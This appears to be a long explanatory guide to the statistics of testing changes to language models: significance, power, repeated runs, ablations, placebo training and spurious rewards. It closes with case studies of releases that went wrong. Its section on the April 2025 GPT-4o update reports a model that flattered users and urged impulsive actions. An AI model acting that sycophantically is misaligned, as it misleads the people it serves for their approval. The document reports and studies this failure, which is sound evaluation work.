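| 8% | 690 | 170 | Impossible |
| 16% | 1,390 | 340 | 80 |
| 32% | 2,780 | 690 | 170 |

Testing a narrow change takes fewer items because most answers stay the same. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. That size is sensible for a public benchmark that many people will use to compare similar models, but excessive for a team that only cares about gains of 10 points or more.

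A test with 80 per cent power still misses one in five real effects of the chosen size. A smaller test misses more, and it exaggerates the effects it finds. With 100 items and d = 0.16, an observed gain has to be nearly 8 points to be significant. A true 6-point gain would therefore be significant only about a third of the time, when chance had raised the observed gain above that threshold. A team that finds no significant gain on such a test shouldn't conclude that the change did nothing.

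### Questions that share a contract

The calculations so far assume that the items are independent. The contract team's lawyers might have written four questions about each of 100 contracts, and a version that misreads one contract may get all four wrong. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the covariances between items in the same group.

If items come in groups of m and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With four questions per contract and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the interval widens to about 1 to 11 points. With a correlation of 1, the team would in effect have only 100 items, and the interval would include zero.

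The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that it tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only a tenth. The team can compute the standard error with and without the correction from its own results. If the two differ a lot, it should add new contracts before adding more questions about the old ones.

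### Running each question several times

Sampling more answers to each question is usually easier than adding questions. Averaging those answers reduces the noise from sampling outputs, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

The team can measure the variance from sampling by running the same version twice. Suppose 10% of results change between runs, for both the old version and the new one. Sampling then accounts for 0.10 of the 0.1564 variance in the paired differences. With five answers per question from each version, that part falls to 0.02, and the standard error falls from 2.0 points to √(0.0764/400) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to 1.2 points. The team must average the answers to each question first, because treating 400 questions with five answers each as 2,000 independent questions would make the result look far too precise.

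Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, noise from sampling outputs usually exceeds noise from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison needs an 11-point gap to reach significance. Either pairing the comparison or averaging over sampled outputs lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

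Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system under test. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Its results at temperature 0 varied just as much from run to run.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The same system's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each system, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Wang objects to using variation between runs as the only measure of noise, because every run uses the same questions. Nine runs can show that one agent is better at those 500 tasks, but whether they can show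 that it is better at similar tasks also depends on the number of tasks tested.

Repeated runs are also useful with current models. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark for locating objects in images, ran every model three times. On one of its measures, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored about 6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models within each pair differed by at most 1 point, which is too little to rank them.

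### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure reliability. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an item succeeds in c of m runs, the estimates for that item are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. The benchmark's score is the average over items. For an item that succeeds in six of ten runs, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 97% and pass^3 is 20/120 = 17%.

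In one of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard the failed attempts and benefit from the higher pass@5. The contract assistant's users can't tell which of five answers is right, so pass^k matters more to them. With k = 3, it estimates how often three colleagues who ask the same question would all get the right answer.

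Reporting only the best attempt also makes models with variable results look more capable than they are. *AutoLab* (2026) found this effect in best-of-three scores when it tested 11 models on long research and engineering tasks, so it reports the average as well.

### Comparing several versions or many scores

The 5% level applies to one comparison. If the team trains several versions, or checks 20 types of clause separately, it will probably find a "significant" difference somewhere even if nothing has changed.

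*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models. It recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, using an analysis of variance that accounts for each question's difficulty, and then comparing pairs with a stricter threshold. With only two models, the first step gives the same result as the paired test.

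Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair falsely showed a difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did after it.

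Chance alone would produce a statistic at least as large as the contract team's 9 with a probability of about 0.0027. That passes the corrected threshold for ten comparisons (0.005) but narrowly misses the one for 20 (0.0025). The team can avoid most of this correction by naming one main comparison in advance, the distant-clause score of the version it intends to release. It can still look for ideas in the results by clause type, then test them on new questions.

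### Which benchmarks can guide development

Developers who train models from scratch have a harder version of this problem. They can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they train small models and hope the best dataset for those is also the best for the large one. Magnusson and colleagues tested this by training models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds, then ranking the datasets by the largest models' average scores.

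Comparing models with 150 million parameters on the average of ten benchmarks correctly predicted the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation. Very small models already gave useful predictions on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, predictions from models close to full size were little better than guessing. A benchmark tended to work well if scores changed little between training runs or if they differed widely between datasets.

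In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the ratio of signal to noise on 30 benchmarks and hundreds of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by their average. The ratio predicted how often comparisons of small models identified the better dataset, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone did.

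Heineman and colleagues also replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a measure of how probable the model finds the correct answer. The table shows the effect on some benchmarks. The last two columns give the share of decisions that models with 150 million parameters got right:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, probability | Decisions, usual score | Decisions, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
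| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The improvement on the two mathematics benchmarks, Minerva MATH and GSM8K, is less useful than it looks. Heineman and colleagues judge whether a decision is right by applying the same measure to small and large models, so their result shows that probabilities in small models predict probabilities in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that probabilities in small models did not predict which large models would solve more of these mathematics problems, although they did predict which would solve more programming problems.

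Adding questions doesn't always help. Sixteen of MMLU's subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and led to the right decision 2.6 percentage points more often. Some of the noisy subjects have faulty answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their answer keys, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a high ratio shows only that a benchmark separates models consistently, so a team that selects questions by ratio alone may drop the ones that test the capability it wanted to measure.

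*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the developers removed BoolQ from their development tests because models tended to switch between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. CruxEval, which asks models to predict a program's inputs or outputs, was also noisy, but they kept it because it measured something their other tests didn't. They reported it separately so that it wouldn't swamp the coding average. Where they could, they also went back to using full test sets instead of samples of 1,000 questions. For a later stage of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that running LiveCodeBench, a small programming benchmark, ten times per model was enough to make it stable.

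The contract team has too few models to calculate a useful signal, but it can still use the measure of noise. Heineman and colleagues found that variation across the last checkpoints of one training run closely tracked variation between runs with different seeds. The team could therefore roughly estimate the noise from training by testing the last five or so checkpoints of its fine-tuning run, without training again.

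### Reasoning gains within the noise

In early 2025, many research groups reported that reinforcement learning had made small models much better at mathematics. They often relied on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. One more correct answer raises the AIME score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested these models again under the same conditions, with ten runs each on the smallest benchmarks. The table shows average scores and standard deviations for the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and three models that other groups had trained from it:

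| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (before) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 5.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%. Among models trained from the same base model, they considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

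They also point out that most of the new models' scores on AIME'24 fall within the range of the original model's single runs. This is a good reason to distrust a score from one run, but it doesn't show that a ten-run average is equally unreliable. The standard error of a ten-run average is about a third of the standard deviation of single-run scores. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, more than random variation in sampled outputs would usually produce. But the gain was only 1.7 points on AIME'25 and 1.0 on AMC'23, so the larger gain may be specific to AIME'24's 30 problems, and more runs on the same problems can't show whether it is.

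Other training methods produced gains much larger than the noise. OpenThinker, which was trained on worked solutions written by a stronger model, scored 30.5 on AIME'24 and 26.0 on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for the model it started from. The study covers small models from early 2025, so its conclusion about reinforcement learning may not hold for later ones.

DeepScaleR's gain depends on the number of attempts. Its accuracy on AIME'24 rose by 9.0 points for a single attempt but by only 0.2 points for the best of ten. The training seems mainly to have made it more reliable on problems that the original model could solve occasionally.

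### When 20 to 50 questions are enough

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks, on the assumption that early changes have large effects. With so few items, the team should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using McNemar's statistic. If all the changed items are gains, a result needs six of them to be significant at the 5% level (a probability of 3%), because five give a probability of 6%. Six gains amount to 30 points on a 20-item test and 12 points on a 50-item test, and no smaller gain can be significant.

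The sample-size formula is only approximate at this scale, but it gives a similar result. If a change fixes 22% of items and breaks 2%, the team needs about 40 items to detect the 20-point gain. A missing tool or a badly misleading prompt can easily have an effect that large.

Small tests are much less reliable when the team runs them only once. In a test of five tasks, one of Jarmak's coding agents led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one task. When she then ran each agent three times, the lead on that task disappeared and the overall difference fell to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero.

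Fifty questions are also too few to rule out modest damage. If a change lowers accuracy on routine questions from 99% to 96.5%, the new version would answer all 50 correctly about one time in six. The contract team could therefore use 50 questions to choose between training ideas that might raise the score by 20 points, but before a release it should run the full 400 and several hundred routine questions.

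## How do you show that the change caused the gain?

The contract team's fine-tuned assistant answered 66% of the distant-clause questions correctly, against 60% for the old version, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But something other than the fine-tuning may have produced it. The team can rule out most of the alternatives by rerunning the test, though each one needs a different rerun:

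| What else could have raised the score | How to check |
|---|---|
| The release contained another change, such as a new system prompt | Undo one change at a time and rerun the test |
| The two versions ran with different prompts or harnesses | Rerun the old version in the new version's set-up |
| The new version used more computation | Give the old version the same budget |
| The training data contained test items | Test both versions on newly written items |
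| The harness or grader favoured the new version by mistake | Read the responses whose grades changed, repair the fault and regrade both versions |

The old version's score needs as much scrutiny as the new one's. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its official score or the score from a standardised evaluation. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when the original was tested properly. The likely causes included the prompt format, the way the grader extracted answers, the sampling temperature and the limit on output length. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but Chandak and colleagues reply that training should at least beat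 a prompt improvement that needs no training.

When a run takes place can also affect its score. Anthropic has noticed that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured the effect formally. The contract team should therefore alternate between the two versions during testing, instead of comparing Friday's run with one from last month.

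### Faults that reward a habit

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic's Applied AI team, describes a test in which a newer model scored nine points higher than its predecessor on data-analysis tasks. The gain looked big enough to report to Anthropic's researchers, but Buleandra read the transcripts first and found that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is normally sensible, but in this test it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. The article doesn't give the corrected scores, so the newer model may still have been somewhat better.

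Repeated runs would not have exposed this fault because the habit was consistent, and a larger test would only have made the nine points look more certain.

The contract team has 64 pairs of responses to compare, 44 where the answer went from wrong to right and 20 where it went from right to wrong. In each pair, it can find where the two versions' responses diverge. The fine-tuning probably worked as intended if most of the 44 gains come from the assistant quoting a second clause that it used to miss, but probably didn't if most come from tidier formatting.

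Making a deliberately harmful change is another way to find grading faults, because it should lower the score. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* reports that typos in the prompts raised the scores of Anthropic's Haiku models on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but not on two other benchmarks. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code, and the grader scored only the last one. As the typos increased, Haiku switched to a single block about 20% of the time, so the grader scored more of its code.

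Agents can also gain points by looking up the answer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warns that tests built from old public bugs may let an agent find the published fix. If a new version comes with better search tools, the team should rerun the test with access to the fix blocked before concluding that the model has become better at programming.

### Ablation

An ablation removes or reverses one part of a change to see what that part did. Suppose that, in the same invented release, an engineer had also added a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to look for clauses that limit the first one. There are four combinations to test:

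| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 60% | 64% |
| New weights | 65% | 66% |

The new prompt and the new weights together raised the score by 6 points. Removing the prompt from the finished release lowers the score by 1 point, and removing the weights lowers it by 2, so a team that ran only these two ablations might conclude that neither part matters much. But adding only the prompt to the old version raises the score by 4 points, and adding only the weights raises it by 5. The two effects overlap, presumably because both parts make the assistant look for a second clause. The team could have gained 4 of the 6 points from the prompt alone, without any training.

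With 400 questions, differences of 1 or 2 points are well within the noise, so the team would need repeated runs before choosing between these combinations. The number of combinations also doubles with each added part, from four with two parts to 32 with five. A team with five parts could instead add each part alone to the old version and remove each part alone from the new version, which takes ten runs in addition to those of the old and new versions themselves.

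Ablations should also measure the final result. In a review of research on coding agents, Jarmak found that improvements measured at one layer of a system often don't improve the outcome of the whole task. For example, better search software might retrieve clause 41 for the contract assistant more often without changing its answers.

### Equal budgets and placebo changes

If the new version thinks for longer or takes several attempts, the team needs to compare it with the old version using the same amount of computation (an equal-budget baseline). For example, if the new assistant writes three times as much before it answers, the team could have the old version answer each yes-or-no question three times and take the majority. If the old version had a 60% chance on every question, the majority would be right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time, which is most of the way from 60% to 66%.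 The real improvement from voting would probably be smaller, because voting makes the assistant worse on questions that it usually gets wrong. The team should know whether it is paying for training or for extra computation, even if customers don't care which one improves the answers.

Extra training needs a similar baseline. A placebo change copies everything about the real change except the ingredient that is supposed to work. The contract team could fine-tune the old model on another 3,000 questions about the same leases, each answerable from a single clause, with answers of the same length and format. If the distant-clause score still rises by 6 points, the model has probably learned something about leases or the expected format. For a change to the system prompt, the placebo could be a sentence of the same length with no reference to other clauses.

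A placebo requires another training run, and the two runs differ partly by chance. A placebo is therefore more useful for a method that the team plans to reuse than for a one-off release.

### Random rewards that improved mathematics scores

The most striking result from a placebo change comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one against the known solution, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the rest of the method and replaced the reward. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After 300 training steps, it had gained:

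| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives the model no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters as large a gain as correct rewards did. Only the remaining 7.7 points are evidence that the model learned from which answers were right. When no answer earned a reward, the model didn't change, so the gain from the coin toss did depend on the random updates.

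The result mostly did not carry over to other model families. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, rewards for random or wrong answers nearly always left scores flat or lowered them, and the OLMo models gained substantially only from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that two training methods published by other groups improved Qwen models but often not the others. They advise researchers to test such methods on several model families.

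The researchers attributed the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of often writing Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0% of the time. Training on uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% or more. This shift accounts for only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%.

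In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues added a mechanism that could strengthen such habits. The training algorithm clips its updates, which limits how much each one can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token that the model already chooses 85% of the time has a cap of 102%, which it can never reach, while a token at 50% can rise only to 60%. Random rewards could therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

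### Replies to the random-reward result

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it reproduced none. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved its results, but random rewards did not reliably improve them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers.

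Shao and colleagues' results on AIME fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME'24. On AIME'25, whose questions are newer than the models, every reward other than the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, 4.5 points is little more than one problem on an exam this short. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is also an imperfect comparison, because they changed both the training problems and the test.

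A poor baseline also explains some of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the original model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only returned the model to its score without that format. Shao's group had itself found, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, which was close to the gain from the placebo training.

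Neither explanation seems complete. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that switching it off often improved the results. They also found that random rewards improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers. They suggest that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. But they note that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so the Llama result is weak evidence against contamination.

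Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used synthetic arithmetic problems and copies of an OLMo 2 model saved at different points in its training. They trained two copies 16 times each, using identical stored answers and identical random rewards. The copy from the end of general pre-training started at 2.5% and gained 2.9 points on average. A slightly later copy, which had begun training on more specialised data, started at 13.5% and gained 13.7 points on average, and its best run reached 57.0%. The model can't have memorised answers to newly generated problems, though it may have trained on similar ones. Results varied so much between runs that a single run would have been weak evidence.

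According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, it is still unclear why random rewards can raise scores, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. A team can evaluate its own training method without knowing why. If random rewards raise the score on the same model and test, the team can't attribute that part of the gain to its better reward.

### The contrast between four groups

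A placebo shows whether the active ingredient mattered. Control items show whether the improvement is specific to the intended capability. Suppose the contract team has 400 items in each of its four groups, after making some of the control items harder:

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract, two clauses | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| Short contract, two clauses | 82% | 83% | +1 |
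| Long contract, one clause | 78% | 79% | +1 |
| Short contract, one clause | 94% | 94% | 0 |

As before, we subtract 1 point for handling two clauses and 1 for reading long contracts, then add back the change on the easiest items, which is zero. That leaves 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4 points that are specific to combining distant clauses.

Those 4 points are much less certain than the original 6. If the difference in each of the four groups has a standard error of 2 points, the variances add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, and the standard error of the contrast is √16 = 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12, so the fine-tuning may have taught the assistant what the team intended, or it may have improved two more general skills by a few points each.

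To detect a true contrast of 4 points with 80% power, the team needs a standard error of 4/2.8 = 1.43 points. The present standard error is 2.8 times that, so the test needs 2.8² = 7.84 times as many items, or roughly 3,100 in each group and more than 12,000 in all. Few companies would pay lawyers to check that many. A 12-point contrast would need only about 350 items per group, so this method suits changes with large, specific effects. Building all four versions of an item from the same lease also reduces the noise.

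The team can release the new version without establishing the contrast. It can then report that accuracy on distant-clause questions rose by 6 points, but it shouldn't claim that the fine-tuning specifically taught the assistant to combine distant clauses.

The evaluation software company Braintrust (2026) describes the same subtraction in an experiment on damage to a model's capabilities. A fine-tuned model read emails in chunks, extracted a fact from each and combined the facts. One task was about who had sent each email, and the control task was about whether each email had a certain property. Comparing the model's losses on the two tasks cancels out any general decline.

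The control task took three attempts to build because extracting its fact had to be about as hard as identifying the sender. A separate model identified the sender about 45% of the time but spotted web links 99% of the time, so a control based on links would have been far too easy. Braintrust accepted a control only when the two scores were within five points of each other.

### Writing predictions and thresholds first

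Braintrust's experimenter also predicted the sign of the result before running the test. Once the results are in, people can find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. If the contract team's scores had risen equally on long and short contracts, someone could have said that the fine-tuning taught the assistant how clauses override each other, and that this had always been the aim. A capability statement with dated predictions makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterward.

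Repeatedly testing for significance raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose the team checks after 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. Two equally good versions would then appear to differ about 13% of the time. The team should fix the number of questions beforehand or use a stricter threshold at each check.

The team should also specify how many points a score can move and still count as "staying still". The score on the short two-clause group rose by 1 point with a standard error of 2, so its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 5. That is compatible with either no change or a gain almost as large as the one on the targeted group. If the team had required the whole interval to lie within 3 points of zero, it would have known before testing that 400 items were too few.

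A suitable plan for the hypothetical release might fit on half a page. In it, the team would commit to releasing the new version only if distant-clause accuracy rose by at least 4 points, the interval excluded zero and accuracy on routine questions fell by no more than 1 point. The team would also specify the version, prompt and grader, and what it would do if the grader turned out to be faulty, such as regrading both versions.

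### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such a plan in advance for AI medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

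The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications states which changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

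An earlier version, which the FDA issued in December 2024, said that the protocol includes acceptance criteria defined in advance, and that test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The guidance is not binding, and some changes still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. In 2026, an international forum of medical device regulators finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

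These plans are meant to protect patients, so they are designed to check whether the changed device is good enough. A device can meet the criteria regardless of which part of the change was responsible. A developer who also wants to know the cause would have to add ablations or a placebo to the protocol. The contract team could use the same three-part structure unchanged. The description would be the capability statement, and the protocol would contain the test and the thresholds. The impact assessment would take the most thought, because the team would have to list what the fine-tuning might damage before seeing any damage.

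## How do you find effects outside the intended capability?

Even if the hypothetical contract team tests for every kind of damage on its list, the fine-tuning may damage something nobody thought to include. OpenAI and Anthropic, which test far more than a small company can, have both published detailed accounts of releases that went wrong in this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's flagship model at the time, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up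 and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before the release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' impressions and went ahead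 with the release.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A model that had learned to please the people who rate it would score well on that measure even if its advice had got worse.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal data. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let users who want to give direct feedback try some releases early.

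In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had expanded its tests. He adds that a team with so many good measurements can easily believe they cover everything important. He also suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most requests and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the average scores were accurate even though the release was a mistake.

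### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster responses on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the reduction on April 7.

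The second change, made on March 26, was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as a record of why it made each edit. The change was supposed to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning on every later turn. The model had less and less record of what it was doing, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

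The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of these, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

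On April 16, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. It didn't publish the size of that evaluation or the number of others it ran. A single drop among many tests could be chance, but chance is less likely to produce the same drop in two models.

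The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could hardly distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

### Why the tests missed the damage

The four failures in these two accounts had different causes and need different remedies:

| What went wrong | Example | What could have caught it |
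|---|---|---|
| No test existed | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | A test for each published rule of behaviour |
| The team didn't run the relevant test | The length limit | The broader set of evaluations, before release |
| The tests never reached the faulty state | The deleted reasoning | Test sessions that sit idle for more than an hour |
| The team measured the loss and accepted it | Lower reasoning effort | A trial that asks users whether the speed is worth it |

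Running more of the existing tests would have helped only with the length limit. Anthropic doesn't say whether the evaluation that showed the drop existed before the release. If it didn't, the length limit belongs in the first row.

Lower reasoning effort is the hardest case to prevent by testing. The tests correctly found a small loss in quality, but no score could measure how much quality users would give up for speed. Usage data could also have misled Anthropic, since most users kept the default that others were complaining about.

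The contract team could fail in all four ways. It might have no test for contracts that don't answer the question, or skip its supply-agreement questions because the training data contained only leases. It might test only the first question in each conversation and miss a fault that appears after the fifth. Or it might accept a 1-point loss on routine questions that comes entirely from wrong expiry dates, which customers notice.

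### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

Some damage is hard to see because an equal number of improvements offsets it. The clearest cases come from compression, where developers want a smaller or cheaper copy that behaves like the original. A common method is quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with the originals on seven benchmarks, using six quantization schemes. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. The only scheme that caused almost no flips kept the weights at 8 bits and left the other calculations at 16.

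The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though on a question with four options a right answer can change to three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the gap on MMLU averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so small disturbances change wrong answers more often. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of this model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

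Suppose a model with similar rates answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. About 30 of its right answers become wrong, and about 52 of its wrong answers change. If half of those 52 change to the right option, the model gains 26 correct answers and loses 30. Its accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong. Half is more than the one third expected by chance, because the right option is often the model's second choice.

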